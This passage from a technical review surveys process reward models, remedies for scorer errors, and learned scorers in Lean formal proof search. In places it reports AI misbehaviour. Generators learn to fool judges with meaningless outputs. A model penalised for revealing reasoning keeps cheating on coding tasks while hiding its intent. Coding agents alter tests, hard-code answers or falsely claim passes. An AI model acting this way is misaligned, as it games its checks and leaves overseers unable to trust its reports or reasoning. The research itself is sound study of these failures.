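Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model per setting, and the panel consists of language models that may share blind spots with the judges. The researchers also propose a warning sign that needs no panel, which compares the probability the generator assigns to the same answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's reward, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

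### What the remedies achieve and cost

Researchers have tested most remedies against only one kind of error, according to Gupta and Joshi. A remedy that works when the scorer is used to select reasoning steps also may not work when the scorer is used to train the agent.

#### Hard negatives

A *hard negative* is a wrong example that resembles a right one. PRISM, proposed by Agrawal and colleagues, trains a scorer on pairs of right and wrong next steps for the same partial solution, using the ranking loss. Existing PRM800K labels gave about 26,000 pairs. The researchers raised the total to about 220,000 without new human labels by taking later steps from the same solution and treating them as wrong next steps because they came too early.

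PRISM reduced the share of flawed steps that the Qwen scorer from earlier sections accepted on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of sound steps it rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. If whole candidates had these error rates and half of them were right, the formula above would put the limit of selection at 65% instead of 58%. The ranking loss alone reduced false acceptances only to 61.1%, and the extra examples with an ordinary loss only to 67.0%, so most of the gain came from combining the two. These results may overstate PRISM's benefit, since its training pairs and PRMBench both come from PRM800K. Treating early steps as wrong may also teach the scorer to reject valid shortcuts.

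Agrawal and colleagues report that PRISM improved both beam search and the choice among finished solutions. A 1.5-billion-parameter generator trained with PRISM reached 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% for one trained with the original scorer, but it did slightly worse on two of the other five test sets. In *VeriGate*, Gupta and Joshi describe a related experiment in which training on a PRM reduced GSM8K accuracy from 71.1% to the same 31.2%. If both generators had the same accuracy before training, PRISM prevented less than a third of the loss in accuracy.

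#### Causal score correction

In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) try to remove the influence of surface features from an existing scorer. They use sparse autoencoders to find features inside the scorer that are unusually active or inactive on wrong steps with high scores. For each new step, they set these features to a range of typical values, recompute the score each time, and average the results, weighting each by how common its value is. The final score therefore does not depend on how active those features were in the step itself.

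With beam search and a fixed generator, the correction raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. It helped in all 12 combinations of generator, scorer and dataset. Changing the selected features lowered the scores of overrated wrong steps by about 0.04 on average, while changing random features barely changed them. The study by Dontsov and colleagues lacked this kind of intervention. The intervention shows that the features affect the score, but not that they represent style, since a feature could also respond to a type of problem on which the scorer often errs.

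The method takes considerable work and computation. Developers need a sparse autoencoder for each layer of the scorer, hand-labeled examples of overrated steps, and several computations for every score. Song and colleagues did not train a generator on the corrected scores, and one trained on them might find other features to exploit.

#### Several scorers

An *ensemble* combines several scorers so that one scorer's mistake counts for less. If three scorers each accept a kind of flawed step 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three accept it only 0.1% of the time. If they make the same mistakes, the figure stays near 10% even though the developer is running three scorers. Shared errors seem common. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges were worth about two independent votes. In that study, smarter ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the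 gap to nine independent judges, although another study had better results. Neither study tested its method in reinforcement learning.

#### Retraining on current output

A scorer can become less accurate when the generator improves, even if nobody has trained the generator on its scores. In one study surveyed by Gupta and Joshi, a checker without access to reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak generators but only 17% from strong ones. Retraining the scorer on the current generator's output addresses this problem, but each round needs new labels.

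The best evidence for retraining comes from a judge that generators learned to fool with short, meaningless outputs. Retraining the judge on known tricks cut its average number of false acceptances during reinforcement learning from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without retraining. A new search still found tricks that fooled the retrained judge 9% to 31% of the time. Lightman and colleagues had found repeated retraining unstable, so developers need to test each new scorer on fixed examples before replacing the old one.

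#### Requiring a right outcome

Developers can also reward good steps only when the final answer is right. A generator then gets no reward for an empty remark or for reasoning that never reaches an answer. But the rule provides no signal on problems where every attempt fails, and a wrong step can still get rewarded in a solution that happens to end correctly. The rule also needs a reliable check of the outcome, so it helps in training but not in choosing steps before there is an outcome to check.

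*VeriGate* does almost the opposite, relying on checked final answers and using the PRM only for problems on which every attempt failed. According to Gupta and Joshi, this avoided the hacking that occurred when the PRM supplied the whole reward. Given this result and PURE's use of a few checked answers, outcome checks are the most promising remedy for training where they are available, because they add information that the scorer doesn't have.

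### Keeping the reasoning readable

Rewarding reasoning text can also make it less useful for monitoring what a model is doing. If a scorer penalises reasoning that reveals a shortcut, the generator can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) observed the second outcome in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. When they penalised suspicious reasoning too strongly, the model kept cheating on coding tasks but hid its intent. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, during reinforcement learning. Such a policy avoids directly rewarding reasoning that merely looks good, but it also rules out training on a PRM that reads this text. Selecting steps from a fixed generator carries less of this risk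 because the generator doesn't learn from the scores, although a selector can still favour the candidates that reveal the least.

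## How formal proof search differs from open-ended reasoning

In formal proof search, a generator writes a proof in a formal language and a proof assistant checks every step. Learned scorers still guide the search, but a proof's correctness does not depend on them. Much of this work uses the proof assistant Lean and its library of checked mathematics, Mathlib.

### A short proof in Lean

Suppose it is raining, and it is either Saturday or Sunday. Then either it is raining and Saturday, or it is raining and Sunday. *Aristotle* (2025), a report by the company Harmonic on its theorem prover of the same name, uses this law of logic to illustrate a search. In Lean, with p for rain, q for Saturday and r for Sunday, a proof can look like this:

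```lean
example (p q r : Prop) (hp : p) (hqr : q ∨ r) : (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r) := by
  cases hqr with
  | inl hq => exact Or.inl ⟨hp, hq⟩
  | inr hr => exact Or.inr ⟨hp, hr⟩
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The first line states the theorem, with hp and hqr as names for the two assumptions. The other lines are *tactics*, commands that transform the current goal. Before the first tactic, Lean shows this state, where ⊢ marks the goal:

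```
hp  : p
hqr : q ∨ r
⊢ (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r)
```

Suppose the generator proposes three tactics for this state:

| Candidate | Result in Lean |
|---|---|
| `exact Or.inl ⟨hp, hqr⟩` | Error: this needs a proof of q, but hqr only gives "q or r" |
| `left` | One new goal: p ∧ q |
| `cases hqr` | Two new goals: the old goal assuming q, and the old goal assuming r |

Lean rejects `exact Or.inl ⟨hp, hqr⟩` and accepts the other two. The tactic `left` changes the goal to proving that it is raining and Saturday. This step is valid because a proof of the new goal would also prove the old one. But it might be Sunday, so the new goal has no proof. The tactic `cases hqr` treats the two days separately, and one more tactic closes each of the resulting goals.

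Simon, Eble and Radons (2026), in *Learning to Plan by Looking Back*, write a proof assistant's behaviour as a function:

T(state, tactic) = an error, a new state, or "no goals remain".

A proof is a sequence of tactics that leads from the starting state to "no goals remain". This definition excludes commands such as `sorry`, which tells Lean to accept a goal without proof. Some tactics may never finish, so in practice the search can set a time limit and count a timeout as a rejection.

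### Validity and promise

Lean decides whether a tactic is valid, so the scorer only has to estimate which of the resulting states are worth pursuing. If the scorer prefers the state after `left`, the system wastes time on a goal that has no proof and may run out of time before it tries `cases hqr`. But the scorer cannot make a false theorem pass, because a proof counts only when no goals remain and Lean's *kernel*, a small core program, has checked all of it. In the counting problem from earlier sections, by contrast, a scorer that prefers the double-counting step can make the system give the wrong answer, 83.

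Lean never accepts an invalid proof, so the limit on accuracy in the model by Agrawal and colleagues is 100%, even though Lean often rejects true steps. *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its prover's logs. The theorem states that if a number greater than 10 is both a square and a cube, it is at least 64. The generator's first five attempts all assumed that the number was below 64, showed that its square root was below 8, and then claimed that its cube root was below 4. The claim is correct, but the automatic tactic the generator had chosen could not prove it, so Lean rejected all five attempts at that line.

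A rejection therefore means only that this tactic did not prove the step. The system kept the accepted lines and gave the generator the rejected line with Lean's error message. In its next attempt, the generator proved the claim by cubing both sides of an inequality, and Lean accepted the finished proof.

### From choosing theorems to estimating the value of goals

Early learned models guided proof search by choosing among existing statements. In *premise selection*, a model picks theorems from a library that may help with the current goal. In *clause selection*, an automatic prover keeps deriving new statements, called clauses, from old ones, and a model chooses which clause to work on next. Both choices affect how long the search takes but not whether the resulting proof is valid. Provers still use premise selection. VERITAS, for example, ranks 176,873 Mathlib declarations by relevance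 to the current goal, though without this step it proved only one fewer theorem with each generator.

In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-f used a language model to write the proof steps themselves, in a formal language called Metamath. According to George, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LeanProgress*, GPT-f and related provers used best-first search and ranked each state by the probabilities of the tactics leading to it:

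score = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ,

where pᵢ measures how likely the generator was to write tactic i. The generator thus serves as its own scorer. This favours familiar-looking tactics, whether or not they bring the proof closer to completion.

HyperTree Proof Search (2022) adapted Monte Carlo tree search to proofs, where a state needs only one successful tactic, but a tactic such as `cases` can create several goals and succeeds only if the search proves all of them. According to Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof then added a value network in the style of the game-playing program AlphaZero. Such a network estimates how promising a state is without finishing the proof. Together with a geometry system, AlphaProof reached silver-medal level on the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Its developers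 published the method in 2025.

#### How Aristotle uses value

Aristotle uses one language model both to propose tactics and to estimate the value of states. At each state, the search picks the tactic with the highest optimistic estimate, which includes a bonus for tactics that the search has rarely tried and the model often proposes. If the tactic creates several goals, the search continues with the one that has the lowest pessimistic estimate, which is usually the hardest.

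Working on the hardest goal first saves time. Suppose a tactic creates two goals, the search has a 90% chance of proving one and a 30% chance of proving the other, and each attempt takes ten minutes. Starting with the hard goal takes 13 minutes on average, because the search continues to the easy goal only 30% of the time. Starting with the easy goal takes 19 minutes.

The search can also try to prove the negation of each individual goal. If it succeeds, the goal is false and the search can abandon it. The search merges states that differ only superficially, so it does not have to solve the same goal twice.

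On larger problems, another part of Aristotle writes a proof in ordinary language, divides it into small lemmas and translates their statements into Lean. The system then searches for proofs of the lemmas and revises the list if the main theorem remains unproved. With a model of more than 200 billion parameters and some retraining on its own attempts, Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, enough for a gold medal.

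*Aristotle* doesn't report how the system performs without its value estimates, so the result doesn't show how much they contributed. ByteDance's Seed-Prover also reached the gold-medal level in 2025 by writing whole proofs and revising them until Lean accepted one, so tactic-by-tactic search isn't the only way to reach this level.

### What a scorer adds to the generator's own probabilities

A fairer test keeps the generator and the search budget fixed and changes only the scorer. *LeanProgress* and *HunyuanProver* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) did this for tactics. *Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026) did it for whole proofs, comparing its scorer with a random choice. VERITAS allows a similar comparison, but its scorer also sets the search budget for each theorem. miniF2F and PutnamBench contain competition problems, and the Mathlib4 figures come from theorems in Lean's library.

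| Prover and benchmark | Without the scorer | With the scorer | Maximum budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanProgress, Mathlib4 | 41.4% | 45.2% | 32 candidates, two minutes per theorem |
| HunyuanProver, miniF2F | 64.8% | 68.4% | 600 searches of 400 rounds with 8 tactics each |
| Compile to Compress (32B), PutnamBench | 104 of 660 | 110 of 660 | 256 whole proofs |
| VERITAS with Claude Haiku 5.5, miniF2F | 213 of 244 | 212 of 244 | 5 proofs, then 10 rounds of 6 |
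| VERITAS with GPT-6 Luna, miniF2F | 207 of 244 | 202 of 244 | 5 proofs, then 10 rounds of 6 |

#### Predicting the remaining steps

George and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to predict how many tactics a proof still needs. They collected about 80,000 successful proofs and labeled each state with the number of steps left in the shortest proof found. The search then ranked states by

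score = α × progress score + (1 − α) × generator's log-probability score,

where the progress score is higher when fewer steps remain. The improvement in the table came with α = 0.2. With α = 1, which ignores the generator's probabilities, the search proved only 18.5% of the theorems.

The training data may explain why the predictor does so badly alone. Every training state came from a successful proof, so the data included no dead ends. In the example above, the goal that `left` creates is shorter than the old one and looks almost finished, so a model trained on this data could easily rank it first. The predictor also makes some large errors. George and colleagues report that it gave the exact number for 75.8% of test states but was off by 3.15 steps on average, so its wrong predictions missed by about 13 steps on average.

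Even so, the predictor saved computation. The search proved 42.9% of the theorems with the predictor and eight candidates, slightly more than it proved with 32 candidates and no predictor.

HunyuanProver's scorer also predicts the number of remaining steps, but it starts with a rough estimate and refines it. If the possible range is 1 to 8, it first predicts whether the number is in the lower or upper half, then narrows the range until one number remains. The search compares two states by their rough ranges first, so a small error in the exact number rarely matters. With best-first search on miniF2F, replacing the generator's confidence with this scorer raised the number of proved theorems from 158 to 167 out of 244. The same change added seven theorems with an earlier version of the generator. Li, Du and colleagues also list an improvement from 59.4% to 65.9% for another prover, InternLM2.5-StepProver,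 with a learned scorer and the same budget.

#### Better probabilities instead of a separate scorer

BFS-Prover (2025) improves the generator's probabilities instead of adding a scorer. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (Liu, Yu and He, 2026) describes two of BFS-Prover's main components: training on preferences between tactics for the same state, which gives the generator some of the knowledge that a separate scorer would have, and an adjustment for path length.

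The adjustment matters because a sum of log-probabilities falls with every step. A path of ten tactics, each with probability 0.6, scores −5.1, while a path of two tactics, each with probability 0.1, scores −4.6. Best-first search would therefore extend the short path, although the generator assigned both of its tactics a low probability. Dividing each score by the number of steps gives −0.5 and −2.3, which puts the long path first. Cinquin and colleagues found what looks like the same problem in ordinary mathematics, where best-first search kept returning to short partial solutions.

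#### Scoring failed proofs

Li, Tian and Wang trained a generator to repair failed proofs using Lean's error messages. Their scorer estimates whether to repair a particular earlier attempt or start again. They trained it on pairs that rank later attempts above earlier ones on paths that ended in a proof, and a fresh start above attempts that never led to one.

Most of the improvement came from the repairs. With 256 attempts per problem, the original 32-billion-parameter generator solved 41 PutnamBench problems. The version trained to make repairs solved 104 when the system chose at random which attempt to repair, and 110 when it used the scorer to choose. With 64 attempts, it solved 63 either way. The scorer helped more on MathOlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, where it raised the success rate from 30.3% to 34.4%. Running the scorer took less than 0.1% of the total time.

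These results are far below the current best on PutnamBench. Li, Tian and Wang reproduce a leaderboard that lists 668 solved problems for Aleph, a much larger system. That count apparently comes from a version of the benchmark with some newer problems.

Liu, Yu and He use a language model to compare two failed proofs and keep the one that seems easier to repair. In one experiment, they started from ten failed proofs of the same theorem and tried to repair each one five times. Some usually needed only a few rounds of repair, while others rarely succeeded within 32. On theorems from seven real Lean projects, their full system's success rate was 12.8 percentage points higher than the average for its two generators with 32 attempts each, and it used 21.9% fewer model calls. This gain includes the benefits of repairing proofs and combining two generators, so it does not isolate the effect of the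 comparisons.

#### Saving effort on hopeless theorems

VERITAS uses a prompted language model, the Critic, to rank partial proofs and estimate the chance that further search will succeed. Theorems with an estimate below 10% get at most two more rounds instead of ten. With Claude Haiku 5.5 as the model, the search solved two of the 23 theorems with estimates below 10% and 25 of the 35 with higher estimates. With GPT-6 Luna, it solved one of the 29 theorems below 10% and 35 of the 49 with higher estimates.

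Without the Critic, the search proved one more theorem with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 41% higher cost, and five more with GPT-6 Luna at 26% higher cost. The one-theorem difference is within the variation between repeated runs, but the five-theorem difference is larger than the variation seen in three runs.

Lean's error messages contributed more to the number of proofs. When Acharya and colleagues hid the rejected attempts and their errors from the generator, the system proved four fewer theorems with Claude Haiku 5.5 and five fewer with GPT-6 Luna. The system also found 10 and 17 proofs, respectively, by repairing rejected attempts without another call to a language model. It replaced the failing line with standard automatic tactics or tried those tactics on the remaining goals.

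Learned scorers improved results by about four points in the provers that search tactic by tactic, but by little or nothing in VERITAS, whose generator receives Lean's errors and can try again. This may be because a capable generator with detailed feedback already avoids many of the states that a scorer would rank low. However, these provers differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish this.

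### Labels from a checker

Lean can label any tactic as valid or invalid without human annotators or rollouts. Kim and Yun (2026) use these labels as training rewards in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. If Lean accepts the whole proof, every tactic scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later tactics score −0.1. The training combines these scores with a reward for the whole proof.

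Valid tactics in failed proofs still receive a small penalty. This makes sense because a generator rewarded for every valid tactic could fill its proofs with easy steps that don't advance the proof.

With 64 attempts per theorem, a 7-billion-parameter prover improved modestly on miniF2F, from 56.7% to 59.2%. Training on whole-proof rewards alone gave about half of that improvement. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate theorems, the result hardly changed (19.1% before training and 19.0% after). Kim and Yun did not compare Lean's labels with a learned PRM.

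Value labels are harder to get than validity labels, even with a perfect checker. A successful search proves that a goal is provable, but a search may fail either because the goal is false or because the search was too weak. Harmonic trained Aristotle's value estimates on proved states and on nearby states that the search had either disproved or failed to prove after considerable effort. Only the labels for the states it failed to prove are uncertain in the way rollout labels are.

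### A point-by-point comparison

| | Formal proof search in Lean | Open-ended reasoning and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Step | One or more tactics that Lean can run | A line, a paragraph or an action, with boundaries that developers choose |
| State | Lean lists all assumptions and open goals | The text so far, and for an agent an environment that it sees only in part |
| Validity | Lean accepts only valid steps but may reject true claims | People or learned scorers judge, and can make both kinds of mistake |
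| Completion | No goals remain | The system needs an answer key, tests or someone's judgment |
| Going back | The system can return to any earlier state | A system can discard text, but an agent often cannot undo its actions |
| Labels | Validity takes only computer time; value needs a search | Both need people, rollouts or another model |
| Scorer error | Wasted time or a missed proof | Also a wrong answer or a harmful action |

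Knowing how a proof reached its current state can help a scorer, even when the description of that state is complete. George and colleagues' predictor was right about 75.8% of states when it also saw the earlier tactics, and 62.5% when it did not. They suggest that the history reveals the overall strategy. This fits the earlier point that value depends on the generator. Whether a goal has a proof depends only on the goal and its assumptions, but the generator's chance of finding one can depend on the plan it is following.

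The difference in the validity row matters most when a mistake is hard to notice. While solving one of the 2025 IMO problems, Aristotle wrote an informal argument that confused sequences that always decrease with those that never increase and those that decrease at some point, calling all three "decreasing". A person or a learned scorer could easily miss this. The three ideas have different definitions in Lean, so the argument could not pass as written, and Aristotle repaired it while writing the formal proof.

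### When the statement is wrong

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement means what its author intended. In the counting problem, if someone translates "divisible by 2 or 3" with "and" instead of "or", Lean will accept a correct proof that the answer is 16. No scorer or search method can fix this, because the error is in the theorem the system was given to prove.

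Contradictory assumptions are just as bad, because anything follows from them. If a faulty translation requires a whole number to be both less than 3 and greater than 5, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about that number.

Such mistakes occur in published material. When Harmonic ran Aristotle on a few chapters of Terence Tao's Lean-based analysis textbook, the system found counterexamples to four exercises. Acharya and colleagues note that the formal versions of several miniF2F statements are also false or trivial. A false statement lowers a prover's score because it has no proof, while a trivial one raises the score without testing the original problem.

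For the IMO, Harmonic translated the main statements by hand and left the system to translate only the lemmas. This is a good division of labour because a mistake in a main statement changes what the finished proof means. If the system mistranslates a lemma, it may prove something useless or fail to prove anything, but Lean still checks the proof of the main theorem.

### Tests and learned proof graders

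Many tasks have only a partial check, such as a program's tests, which show that it works on the inputs they cover. If a bug affects 1% of inputs, tests on 100 random inputs miss it 37% of the time. An agent can also make the tests pass without solving the problem. Yao describes coding agents that change the tests, hard-code the expected answers or claim that failed tests have passed.

A formal proof of a program can cover every possible input. Yao tested language models on 423 tasks that required writing such proofs in Lean. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of them when it could make up to 50 calls and search Mathlib. Yao also built a tree search in which a controlling agent could branch from the work of other agents. It solved more tasks of intermediate difficulty with fewer tokens, but even though Lean can check proofs exactly, a single agent that worked without interruption did better on the hardest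 tasks.

The specification has to be right here as well. Suppose it only requires a sorting program to return a list in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean will accept a proof that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

Proofs in ordinary language need no translation, but a person or a model still has to judge them. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached the gold-medal level on the IMO problems with such proofs, which human judges graded. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, DeepSeek trained a language model as a grader that finds flaws in proofs and grades them, then used the grades as rewards for a model that writes proofs. A further check examines whether the flaws the grader reports are real. As the proof-writing model improved, DeepSeek used more computation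 to label new proofs that were hard to grade, and trained the grader on them.

This method can handle arguments that nobody has formalised, but the grader's mistakes directly affect the result. Checking the flaws that the grader reports protects sound proofs from invented objections. It does not find flaws that the grader missed, and a generator trained on the grades can still learn to produce proofs with such flaws.

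### What carries over to tasks without a checker

In formal proof search, knowing which steps are valid isn't enough to choose well among them. Lean rejects every invalid tactic, yet learned scorers still helped LeanProgress and HunyuanProver find more proofs. This supports judging whether a step is correct separately from how much it helps the proof, in ordinary mathematics too.

The results also suggest combining a new scorer with the generator's probabilities instead of replacing them, especially if the scorer was trained only on successful runs, as George and colleagues' predictor was.

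Detailed feedback should partly carry over to open-ended tasks. A coding agent can read a compiler error, keep the functions that already work and repair the rest, much as VERITAS does with partial proofs. But code can run without an error and still be wrong, whereas the lines of a proof that Lean accepts are certainly valid. A coding agent that keeps everything up to the first crash may therefore keep an undetected mistake. Li, Tian and Wang leave open whether their method would work with weaker or noisier checks.

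Generating many candidates is much riskier without an exact checker. If a prover writes 256 false proofs in Lean, Lean rejects them all and only time is lost. A learned grader might accept a false proof, so each one generated is another chance for the system to return it instead of reporting failure.

Continuing to work on a solution is also riskier in open-ended reasoning. VERITAS stops when Lean accepts a proof, so a longer search can never lose a theorem it has proved. Without such a check, the system has no clear stopping point, and a revision can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Liu, Yu and He keep a revised proof only if their judge prefers it to the old one. The same rule could reduce harmful revisions in other tasks, but the judge's mistakes could reach the final answer. In Lean, those mistakes can only delay or prevent a proof.
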